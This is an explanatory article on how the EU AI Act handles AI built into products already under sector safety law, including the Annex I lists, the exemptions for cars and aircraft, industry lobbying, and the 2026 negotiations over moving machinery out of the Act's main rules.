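# How established industries shaped the scope and exemptions of the EU AI Act

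## How the EU AI Act treats AI inside regulated products

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, places its heaviest duties on AI systems classed as "high-risk", requires disclosure for uses such as chatbots and synthetic images, and leaves most other AI alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, before the high-risk duties began to apply.

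Much of the AI the Act covers is built into products that had safety laws long before anyone drafted a law on AI, such as lifts, toys, cars, infusion pumps and industrial robots. For each product, lawmakers could either apply the AI Act's duties directly, alongside the product's own law, or rely on the product's own law and add AI requirements to it later. Which approach applies depends on which of two lists in an annex includes the product's law, and manufacturers have argued over those lists since the first drafts.

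The EU AI Act takes most of its mechanisms from European product law. The legal scholar Smuha calls it "product safety legislation at heart" in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. This approach treats an AI system like any other product, so its maker has to make it safe before selling it.

### From essential requirements to the CE mark

Many industrial products in the EU fall under laws that share a template, the New Legislative Framework. Each law covers one family of products and sets essential requirements, which state broadly what a product must achieve. For example, a gas boiler must not leak dangerous amounts of gas. The law leaves technical details, such as valve diameters, to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations draw up at the Commission's request. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission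 has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming they meet the requirements the standard covers.

Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment. For less hazardous products, the manufacturer does this itself by testing the product and compiling a technical file. For riskier ones, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system, or both. Notified bodies are often private testing firms, such as the German TÜV companies, that a national authority has vetted. Either way, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU law, and no government office has approved the product at that stage.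 Public authorities mostly act afterwards, by inspecting goods on the market and ordering unsafe ones withdrawn.

Cars follow a different system, called type approval. A public authority (in Germany, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it, and the manufacturer must then ensure that the cars it builds match the approved type. Binding EU and United Nations rules prescribe individual tests, whereas the New Legislative Framework leaves such detail to voluntary standards. Civil aviation has its own version of type approval, in which aviation authorities issue the certificates.

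The AI Act copies the New Legislative Framework. Its counterpart to the essential requirements is a set of duties for high-risk AI systems in Articles 9 to 15. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must:

- run a risk management system over the system's whole life;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative;
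- draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give users proper instructions and make human oversight possible;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Providers must also have a quality management system, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Harmonised standards are meant to specify the details of these duties too, but they are late. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that by early 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. Six others, including those on risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, were still working drafts, and the standards organisations had set a target of late 2026.

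### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

Article 6(1) determines when AI connected to a product is high-risk. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The AI system is meant to serve as a safety component of a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. Under that law, the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market.

The first condition depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. In a lift, for example, an AI system that detects a person in the doorway and stops the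 doors is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injury. A system that groups passengers' calls to shorten waiting times is performance optimisation, which a 2026 addition to Article 6 excludes from the definition unless a fault in the system could hurt someone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

The provider declares the intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical file, so manufacturers have some control over how the first limb applies to them. The second limb limits that control because it depends on what happens when the system fails, regardless of its declared purpose.

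The second condition relies on lawmakers' existing judgement, in product law, about which products are hazardous enough to need an outside assessor. AI that is critical to the safety of such a product is high-risk. If the manufacturer can always assess the product alone, Article 6(1) does not apply, however sophisticated the AI. Under a recent qualification, products that need an outside assessor only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio spectrum, do not meet the condition.

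Several product laws normally require a notified body but let the manufacturer do without one if it has applied harmonised standards in full. This raises the question of whether such a product "requires" third-party assessment. The European Union addressed this indirectly in its amending regulation, by providing that high-risk classification does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure. This implies that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer can lawfully avoid using a notified body. Under Article 43(3), however, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer cannot use the self-assessment option in practice.

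### Section A and Section B

Article 6(1) refers to a list of laws in Annex I, which is divided into two sections. In the 2024 text, Section A lists twelve laws and Section B lists eight, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, an online copy with the later changes marked.

| | Products covered in the 2024 text | Effect of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Section A | Machinery; toys; recreational craft; lifts; equipment for explosive atmospheres; radio equipment; pressure equipment; cableways; personal protective equipment; gas appliances; medical devices; in vitro diagnostic devices | High-risk duties apply directly, together with the product's own law |
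| Section B | Civil aviation security; two- and three-wheel vehicles; agricultural and forestry vehicles; marine equipment; rail systems; motor vehicles and trailers (two laws); civil aviation, as regards unmanned aircraft | High-risk requirements reach the product only through changes to its own law |

Section A lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework template, and Section B is headed "other" legislation. Machinery was the first entry in Section A until July 2026, when the amending regulation moved it to Section B.

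The difference between the lists comes from Article 2(2), which exempts high-risk AI in products under a Section B law from nearly the whole Act. In the 2024 text, little applied beyond the classification test in Article 6(1), the articles amending the sector laws (102 to 109), and the Commission's duty to review the Act (112). The amending regulation added other provisions to these, including an article on real-world testing. Manufacturers do not have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy or undergo its conformity assessment, and they do not face its fines for breaching those requirements.

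The manufacturer's obligations depend instead on the amended sector law. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* is typical. It adds a paragraph to the 2019 regulation on vehicle safety, under which the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain technical rules on AI safety components in vehicles. The instruction is addressed to the Commission and has no deadline. Carmakers have nothing to comply with until the Commission acts.

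This arrangement is easy to miss because AI in Section B products keeps the high-risk label. Smuha gives cars, toys and medical devices together as examples of products whose AI can be high-risk. DATUREX's *Recital 50*, a copy of the preamble passage that explains the test, lists automotive and aviation products alongside lifts and pressure equipment. Both are correct about classification, but a braking system that relies on AI can be high-risk in law without being subject to any of the Act's high-risk duties. Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Read literally, it leaves a car's voice assistant, which is usually not a safety component, subject to the Act's ordinary disclosure rules but exempts the AI that brakes the car from them.

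### Merging AI checks into existing procedures

Section A manufacturers must comply with two laws. Most of them already keep risk files and technical documentation, often within a formal quality system, and three provisions of the Act let them avoid duplicating this work.

Article 8(2) lets a provider integrate the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the documents and procedures that the Section A law already requires. Under Article 9(10), a company with an internal risk process under other EU law can make the AI risk assessment part of that process or combine the two. Article 17(3) lets a provider with a quality management system under sectoral law add the AI Act's elements to it. Under other articles, a product has a single technical file, a single declaration of conformity and one CE mark covering both laws.

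All three provisions merge procedures without changing the substance of the requirements. A manufacturer may put its analysis of biased training data in its existing risk file, but it must still do the analysis. Financial institutions get more relief. Under Article 17(4), following the governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting most of the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system. Article 17(3) does not let product makers substitute one law for another in this way, and only allows them to do the additional work within their existing quality management systems.

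It is uncertain how much effort the merging saves, since nobody has yet had to do it under binding rules. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the three provisions by 1 August 2027.

### Uses in Annex III and general-purpose models

An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use alone. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. Most of these systems need no notified body, because the provider checks its own compliance. A provider can also avoid the classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk. Occasionally a system falls under both routes. A program for emergency patient triage, for example, appears in Annex III and may also be a medical device,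 in which case the provider follows the conformity procedure in the device law.

A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as parts of many products. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction between models and systems with GPT-4, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that gives people an interface to the model. Article 6(1) concerns systems. Duties on models fall on their developers, have applied since 2 August 2025, and do not depend on Annex I. If a device company builds a diagnostic assistant on another firm's model, Nannini and colleagues would count two regulated objects, with potentially two responsible companies.

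### When the duties begin

Almost none of the high-risk regime is in operation yet. The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were behind schedule.

Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The preamble to the amending regulation applies this rule to types and models, so a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption could last a decade for a lift controller whose design stays the same. It could be much shorter for frequently updated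 software, depending on which updates count as significant.

### An example: software that reads mammograms

Suppose a company sells a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and gives each a score, which a radiologist then reviews.

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, software that its maker intends for diagnosis is a medical device, even if the company sells no hardware. The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa at least. The software moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The risk of a missed tumour or a needless operation would suggest IIb or higher, although companies do argue about classes. The exact class does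 not matter for the AI Act, because IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body.

The program meets both conditions of Article 6(1). It is itself a product under a listed law, the Medical Devices Regulation, so it need not be a safety component, and that law requires third-party assessment. The Regulation is in Section A of Annex I, so the high-risk duties apply directly.

Under the device law, the company must already show that the program is safe and performs as claimed. It needs clinical evidence, a risk management process, a quality management system and a technical file, and it must monitor the product's performance after sale. The AI Act extends these requirements. The company must examine whether its training images represent the women whose scans the program will read and the settings in which hospitals will use it, because a program trained mostly on one population or one make of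 scanner may do worse on others. The risk file must cover fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, as well as physical harm. The program must keep logs, and its instructions must state its accuracy. Its design must help radiologists remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. It must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, including images altered to produce a false reading.

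The company goes through a single approval procedure, which ends in one declaration and one CE mark. Its notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device procedure and may ask for access to the training data if it needs this to reach a conclusion. Notified bodies for medical devices can do this work under their existing status if the authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

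The Act itself avoids some duplication after sale. If the program contributes to a patient's injury, the company reports this under the device law, and Article 73 limits its additional reporting under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. The company also does not have to register the program in the EU's public database of high-risk systems, because that duty covers only Annex III systems. Hospitals, as "deployers", have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the program.

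The high-risk duties do not apply to the program if the company puts it on the market before 2 August 2028 and leaves its design essentially unchanged, but the device law applies from the first sale.

### The industry associations

Seven trade associations appear repeatedly in the debate over which products belong on which list.

- VDMA represents mechanical engineering companies, mainly in Germany, whose products include machine tools and industrial robots.
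- Orgalim is a Brussels federation for Europe's technology industries, including mechanical and electrical engineering, electronics and metalworking.
- MedTech Europe represents manufacturers of medical devices and diagnostics.
- COCIR has a narrower membership in medical imaging, radiotherapy and health software, and mammography falls within its field.
- DIGITALEUROPE represents the digital industry, from software firms to electronics manufacturers, so its members' products come under many different laws.
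- ACEA is the association of Europe's large makers of cars, vans, trucks and buses.
- VDA represents the German car industry, suppliers included.

When the Act became law in 2024, most products made by members of the engineering and medical technology associations fell under Section A, while the carmakers' main product laws were already in Section B.

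## Why cars and aircraft were outside the main rules from the start

The European Commission had a draft that placed motor vehicles outside the AI Act's main rules by January 2021, three months before it published its proposal. The Parliament and the Council kept that exemption in the final text. The car industry's requests in 2020 could therefore have influenced the decision to exempt vehicles, while later requests could at most have helped to protect the exemption.

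### The White Paper and the industry's replies

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document with options for a law. It suggested requirements that high-risk applications would have to meet before sale, and it treated transport as a sector where such applications occur. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Most of these reappear in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

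CLEPA (2020), the European association of automotive suppliers, replied on 26 May. It agreed that some transport applications were high-risk but objected to "one-size-fits-all cross-sectoral legislation" for cars. It wanted AI requirements included in type approval, because a separate check would duplicate testing and might contradict the vehicle rules. It also wanted lawmakers to exempt infotainment, comfort functions and driver-assistance warnings, and to accept future United Nations rules on automated driving as the AI requirements for cars. CLEPA thought the general AI law should apply to vehicles without EU type approval, such as some delivery and off-road vehicles.

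CLEPA also disputed the content of the requirements. It opposed a mandatory rule on data quality, and pointed out that a company using a pre-trained model cannot always trace the data behind it. On human oversight, it argued that nobody can supervise each decision of an automated car in real time, and suggested that assessors check the logic of those decisions before approval. Type approval offered the suppliers a way to get both different requirements and a different procedure.

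DIGITALEUROPE (2020) made a similar request on 12 June. It wanted AI checks to be part of existing procedures, such as vehicle type approval, and sector regulators to remain responsible for enforcement.

CLEPA set out a fuller position in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper it adopted in December 2020. By then it supported a horizontal law for high-risk applications, provided that the technical requirements for cars went into type approval. It mainly argued that regulators should test what a system does and need not examine its algorithms in full. CLEPA reasoned that if rigorous tests before approval show that a car makes the right decisions, there is less need to explain why it made them. The paper is inconsistent about data quality. One annex lists it among the mandatory requirements suitable for high-risk vehicle systems, and another opposes making it mandatory.

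There is less evidence of what carmakers wanted. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Position Paper*, which summarizes a document ACEA wrote in late 2020, the association hoped for "proportionate and flexible" rules. That phrase is too general to link to any particular exemption. Associations also publish only what their members can agree on, so individual carmakers may have asked for more in their own submissions or in meetings.

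### The January 2021 draft

The draft leaked in April 2021, a few days before the official proposal. Tech Monitor dated it to January and quoted its definition of AI. The same definition appears in the copy in *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021*, on the French legal blog hervecausse.info.

In this draft, the Commission wrote that AI safety components in cars, motorcycles and farm vehicles "do not fall within the scope of this Regulation". The Commission would, however, have to take the AI requirements into account when it adopted further rules under the vehicle laws. The draft had a similar arrangement for marine equipment.

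Aircraft and trains would have faced more of the regulation than cars, because the substantive requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy would have applied to them directly, though the rest would not. The preamble justified all these limits by the "particular governance and rule-making systems" of certain sectors.

By the official proposal of 21 April, aviation and rail had the same treatment as cars. The Commission gave no separate reason for this change in the accompanying memorandum, and the car industry had not asked for it in its papers.

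### Two generations of product law

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* distinguished between two generations of product legislation. Assessors would check the AI requirements as part of existing procedures for products under the New Legislative Framework, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The proposal "would not directly apply" to products under "Old Approach legislation (e.g. aviation, cars)".

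Before 1985, European lawmakers generally wrote technical specifications for each product into legislation, a method called the Old Approach. They then abandoned it for most industrial goods but kept it for vehicles and aircraft.

If the AI Act's procedure applied to an emergency braking system, for example, the system's maker or a notified body would assess it, and it would receive a CE mark, which a car as a whole does not have. An approval authority would still judge the car using tests in specific EU or UN regulations. The carmaker would then have two assessments of the same brakes, from different kinds of assessor, with no obvious way to resolve a disagreement. The EU also cannot rewrite the UN regulations alone, because it shares them with other countries.

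This explanation works less well for ships' equipment and trains. EU law already uses notified bodies for both, although marine equipment must also meet international maritime standards and trains need authorisation from a public authority.

The Old Approach explains why these sectors needed separate treatment, but the Commission still had a choice about how much to exempt. The mismatch between assessment procedures was a good reason not to impose the AI Act's procedure on aircraft. It did not mean that the Act's requirements could not apply, and in January the Commission had planned to apply them to aviation and rail without the procedure. Lawmakers could have done the same for cars by making the requirements binding and leaving approval authorities to check them.

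### How little applied in 2021 and 2024

Under Article 2(2) of the proposal, only Article 84, on the Commission's periodic review of the law, applied to high-risk AI in these products. Articles 75 to 82 amended the sector laws so that the Commission would take the AI requirements into account in later rules, but manufacturers had no new duties.

Summaries from the time could mislead because AI in these products kept the high-risk label, as it does in the final Act. *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%*, an overview by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes AI in aviation, motor vehicles and railways among the high-risk systems whose providers would have specific obligations.

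The exemption covered a large and growing use of AI. On the day of the proposal, the car suppliers' association CLEPA predicted in its statement *Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that most active safety systems in new cars would be at least partly AI-based within five years, and that every new vehicle would contain AI by 2030.

The structure survived the negotiations. The full title of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists nine laws that it amends: the eight in Section B and one on collective legal actions by consumers. Lawmakers changed the Section B list slightly from the January draft, adding civil aviation security and dropping a separate directive on railway safety.

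Section B covers the aviation safety law only as regards unmanned aircraft, so AI in an airliner's flight controls is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The Act still affects crewed aircraft indirectly. It amends the aviation law's airworthiness provisions so that the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under them.

### Requests before and after the exemption

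Once the proposal was public, the car industry mostly defended it. CLEPA welcomed the proposal as a step in the "right direction" because cars would remain mainly under their own law, and it asked the Parliament and the Council to support that approach.

Before the Parliament's vote in June 2023, ACEA and thirteen other organisations, including retail and software associations, urged it not to depart significantly from the Commission's text. Agence Europe reported on their joint paper in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*. In July 2023 the German carmakers' association, VDA, explicitly endorsed the exemption in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its position paper for the final negotiations.

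| Date | Request | Text before | Text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | CLEPA: put AI requirements in type approval; exempt infotainment and comfort functions | White Paper: requirements for high-risk uses, including in transport | January 2021 draft: vehicles outside the regulation |
| June 2020 | DIGITALEUROPE: check AI within existing procedures | White Paper | January 2021 draft: vehicles outside |
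| Late 2020 | ACEA: "proportionate and flexible" rules | White Paper | January 2021 draft: vehicles outside |
| December 2020 | CLEPA: a horizontal law for high-risk AI, with technical requirements for cars in type approval | White Paper | January 2021 draft: vehicles outside |
| April 2021 | CLEPA: keep cars under sector law | Proposal: vehicles exempt | 2024 Act: vehicles exempt |
| Before June 2023 | ACEA and thirteen others: stay close to the proposal | Proposal: vehicles exempt | 2024 Act: vehicles exempt |
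| July 2023 | VDA: keep the exemption and vehicle-specific approval | Proposal and Parliament's position: vehicles exempt | 2024 Act: vehicles exempt |

The last three requests cannot have caused the exemption, because the Commission had already drafted it. They may have discouraged lawmakers from removing it, but VDA wrote after the Parliament had voted on its amendments and left the exemption in place.

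The 2020 requests came early enough to influence the draft, and CLEPA's reply of May 2020 resembles the later result quite closely. The December paper preceded the draft by only a few weeks, so the earlier replies are the more plausible influence. But the Commission had its own legal reason to treat vehicles separately, and it imposed less than the suppliers had said they would accept. CLEPA was willing to see technical requirements for high-risk AI written into type approval, while the Commission undertook only to take its requirements into account, without a deadline. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but officials could also have reached the same conclusion from the structure of vehicle law.

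### Why an exempt industry kept lobbying

In its 2023 paper, VDA listed thirteen points it wanted lawmakers to address, which seems a lot for an industry whose main products were exempt. This was partly because carmakers expected the requirements to reach them later. VDA noted that the preamble provided for transferring the requirements into vehicle law, and expected this to take considerable resources.

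The law firm Bird & Bird read the proposal the same way, predicting in *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* that several of the Act's requirements would apply to automated vehicles through delegated acts and could significantly change how companies develop these vehicles.

VDA therefore tried to influence what would be transferred. It asked for enough flexibility to adjust the requirements to vehicles, and wanted type approval law to define which AI in a vehicle counts as high-risk. It even suggested the industry could decide this itself. But lawmakers kept the general test in Article 6(1) for vehicles.

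The association also wanted to limit the definition of "safety component" to parts whose failure endangers people directly. It gave the example of a voice assistant that malfunctions and gives nonsensical answers. The driver argues with it, loses concentration and steers into oncoming traffic. VDA said the assistant was not a safety component, because the accident depended on the driver's reaction, and that existing guidelines on driver distraction already dealt with the problem.

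The final definition does not require the danger to be direct. It also includes danger to property, which the Parliament, with VDA's support, had proposed to delete. Carmakers can still argue that an ordinary voice assistant falls outside the definition, but they did not get wording that would settle the question.

These requests rested on a claim that vehicle rules were already adequate for AI. CLEPA, which represents suppliers, and OICA, the world federation of carmakers' associations, addressed the UN forum on vehicle regulations in their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA's representative told the forum that its existing regulations were still effective for AI "as currently used".

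That qualification matters because the industry's claim covered a fairly limited use of AI. VDA said in the same year that no car yet relied on AI from end to end, and that manufacturers embedded it in conventional software to support existing functions.

In *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems concluded that the main technical safety standards for cars and aerospace covered some of the Act's requirements but did not address AI-specific questions of safety, transparency and human oversight. These standards are separate from type approval law, so the finding does not directly refute OICA, but it does undermine the broader argument that established safety practice made new AI requirements unnecessary, at least in early 2024, before vehicle and aviation regulators had done most of their work on AI.

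### What carmakers wanted after 2024

After the Act became law, the car industry's requests shifted towards overlaps between laws. In November 2024 VDA (2024) proposed a central EU contact point to guide companies through the requirements and help them identify and remove double regulation. In June 2025 the suppliers' paper *Driving AI adoption in automotive* (CLEPA, 2025) called for a clear distinction between horizontal and sector-specific rules. It also warned against overly complex risk assessments and overlapping monitoring in the planned AI Code of Practice.

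Carmakers were also concerned about other digital laws. The recommendations in ACEA's *Digital Omnibus* (March 2026) begin with data protection. ACEA wanted private companies to be able to reuse personal data for scientific research, even when the research has a commercial purpose.

It remained hard in practice to tell where the exemption ended, especially for in-car AI with no obvious safety function. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) suggested that entertainment and convenience features may count as low-risk. It added that type approval law is so extensive that it may also regulate components that do not look safety-related at first, in which case the AI Act would not apply to them directly. A carmaker therefore has to check a vehicle function by function, and two features that share a screen or a camera may fall under different rules.

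The high-risk uses in Annex III can also reach a vehicle, because Article 2(2) exempts only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

One Annex III category, listed under critical infrastructure, covers AI safety components used to manage and operate road traffic. In 2023, VDA worried that this might include the remote computer systems, or "backend", that support connected cars. It asked lawmakers to limit the category to infrastructure outside vehicles, such as traffic lights and barriers, and to borrow the definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive on the resilience of essential services. The final Act uses the directive's definition but omits the explicit limit. A company running a traffic-management service connected to cars must still work out whether its AI is a safety component of road traffic.

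In 2020 CLEPA asked for clarification that monitoring drivers for drowsiness was not facial recognition. The Act's preamble excludes fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, and gives systems that detect tired drivers as an example. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, also leaves out biometric systems that only confirm a person's identity. That exclusion should cover a car that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. But a system that infers whether the driver is angry is emotion recognition, which Annex III lists as high-risk.

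If a haulage company uses an in-cab AI camera to evaluate its drivers' performance, the system can fall under Annex III's employment category, which gives its provider the full set of high-risk duties. The same camera might also be part of a safety system that type approval covers. Read literally, Article 2(2) would exempt a single system that qualifies as high-risk on both grounds, so the outcome may depend on whether the manufacturer treats safety monitoring and performance scoring as one AI system or two.

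## How machinery left the main rules in 2026

Unlike cars, machinery fell under the AI Act's main rules from the first proposal, so makers of machine tools, robots and forklifts expected to comply with both the Act and their own product law. To change that, they needed lawmakers to amend an Act already in force, which lawmakers did in July 2026.

### What machinery law already required of AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act and a new machinery law on the same day in April 2021 and intended them to complement each other. The AI Act would deal with the risks of the AI system itself, and the machinery law would require manufacturers to integrate that system safely into the machine. This helps explain why the resulting Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of 14 June 2023, has few provisions on AI. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027.

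Most of its AI provisions concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour changes. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Software with a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in an understandable way. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the technical file should describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.

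These provisions of the Machinery Regulation overlap with the AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight. They cover data much less fully, because the regulation has no counterpart to the Act's requirement that training data be sufficiently representative.

The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for only six categories of product, including vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. Two of the six concern AI: separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, and machines with built-in safety systems of this kind. In the second case, the outside assessor, called a notified body, examines only the built-in system. Manufacturers of products on a longer list, which includes certain saws and presses, can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. Manufacturers of all other machines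 can do so without meeting that condition.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes high-risk status depend on third-party assessment, so only a small part of the AI in machinery was ever likely to be high-risk. A neural network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near could qualify, but one that sorts scratched parts from good ones on a conveyor belt normally would not.

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or it might also cover models whose behaviour developed during training and which the manufacturer then froze. Manufacturers generally prefer frozen models for safety functions because they can test them before sale, so under the narrower reading very little AI in machinery would count as high-risk.

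### What the engineering industry wanted

In 2025 the industry mostly complained about the number of digital laws it had to follow. On 22 July, CECE (2025), which represents makers of construction equipment, published its requests for the coming simplification package, listing the AI Act alongside EU laws on data sharing and cybersecurity. CECIMO, which represents machine-tool makers, made a similar complaint on 16 October in its *Simplification Priorities For The Digital Omnibus* (2025). The two papers contain a nearly identical sentence on regulatory clarity and proportionality, which suggests that the associations coordinated their requests or worked from a common draft.

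In July 2025 Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, and the head of the software company SAP publicly called for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules. Siemens makes factory automation equipment and industrial software.

Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, proposed moving all of Section A into Section B, which would have taken lifts, toys, medical devices and the other listed products out of the main rules along with machinery. In *Digital Fitness Check*, the German industry federation BDI similarly asked lawmakers to integrate the high-risk requirements for Section A products into sectoral legislation. VDMA, the mechanical engineering association, focused on the law covering its own members, the Machinery Regulation, and wanted it moved to Section B.

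### Governments disagree about how much to change

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties until standards and guidance were available. The proposal also set final deadlines for those duties, and these dates later became law. It left machinery in Section A. A month later, the Commission proposed a separate bill that would move medical devices to Section B.

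In February 2026, 21 governments sent written comments on a draft compromise, and their views on product law varied widely (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

Finland raised Orgalim's proposal. It thought moving the Section A laws, or revising Section A to allow for differences between sectors, could reduce administrative work while preserving essential safety requirements. But it pointed out that this would be a shift away from horizontal regulation and needed discussion. Finland also objected to additions that might delay the omnibus. Denmark thought a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective.

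Germany proposed a *lex specialis* rule, under which the more specific law takes precedence. A manufacturer would count as meeting an AI Act requirement if it complied with a specific provision "with the same objective" in a Section A law. Spain supported the idea on condition that the sector law was at least as detailed as the AI Act. Without that condition, a manufacturer might argue that a general provision on reliable control systems replaced the AI Act's more detailed article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

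Germany also wanted machinery manufacturers that followed the Machinery Regulation's full quality assurance procedure to be treated as meeting the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It wanted to limit the duty to analyse risks to fundamental rights for any high-risk system whose purpose obviously did not directly affect those rights. It also complained that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation defined "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently.

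Germany's drafting suggestions in February would have left machinery in Section A, so they were more modest than the position its chancellor supported in April. In the same comments, Germany said it was still examining questions from industrial companies about legal uncertainty.

Member states' ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described the text as restraining the Commission's ambitions, while Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law, thought it broadly followed the Commission's proposal. Either way, the Council did not want to move the Section A laws. The title of the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), circulated eight days earlier, still described it as an amendment to the AI Act and the aviation safety law and did not mention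 machinery.

### Parliament votes to empty Section A

The Parliament's text went much further, deleting Section A and moving the laws listed there to Section B. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* called this one of the most structurally significant changes in the package. The Portuguese innovation institute IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* identifies the provision as Amendment 44.

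Two co-rapporteurs led the work in committee. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), argued that the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Michael McNamara, a liberal, welcomed a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports both statements along with the committee vote.

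On 26 March the full European Parliament adopted this position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The vote covered a whole package that also included the postponement, which the Council supported too, and a ban on "nudifier" apps that create fake nude images of real people. The result therefore does not show how many members would have voted to empty Section A on its own.

### The talks fail in April

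In April, at Germany's main trade fair for industrial technology in Hannover, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). But by 23 April the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, even though it expected this to cause a conflict with the Parliament.

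Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April and stopped without a deal early the next morning, after about twelve hours. They had already agreed on the new dates but could not agree on Annex I. Because no part of a deal is settled until all of it is, the postponement had to wait too. This put both sides under pressure, since without the postponement the duties for Annex III systems would begin on 2 August 2026.

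Belitz explained that the Parliament wanted some or all Section A products to move towards primarily sectoral rules, while the Council would discuss only technical adjustments. The Parliament's team was also divided. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each Section A law, and wanted to look for alternatives with the Council. Kokalari said the Council needed to show that it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Bracy reports their remarks in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A Siemens spokesperson told Politico that the reform had to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation".

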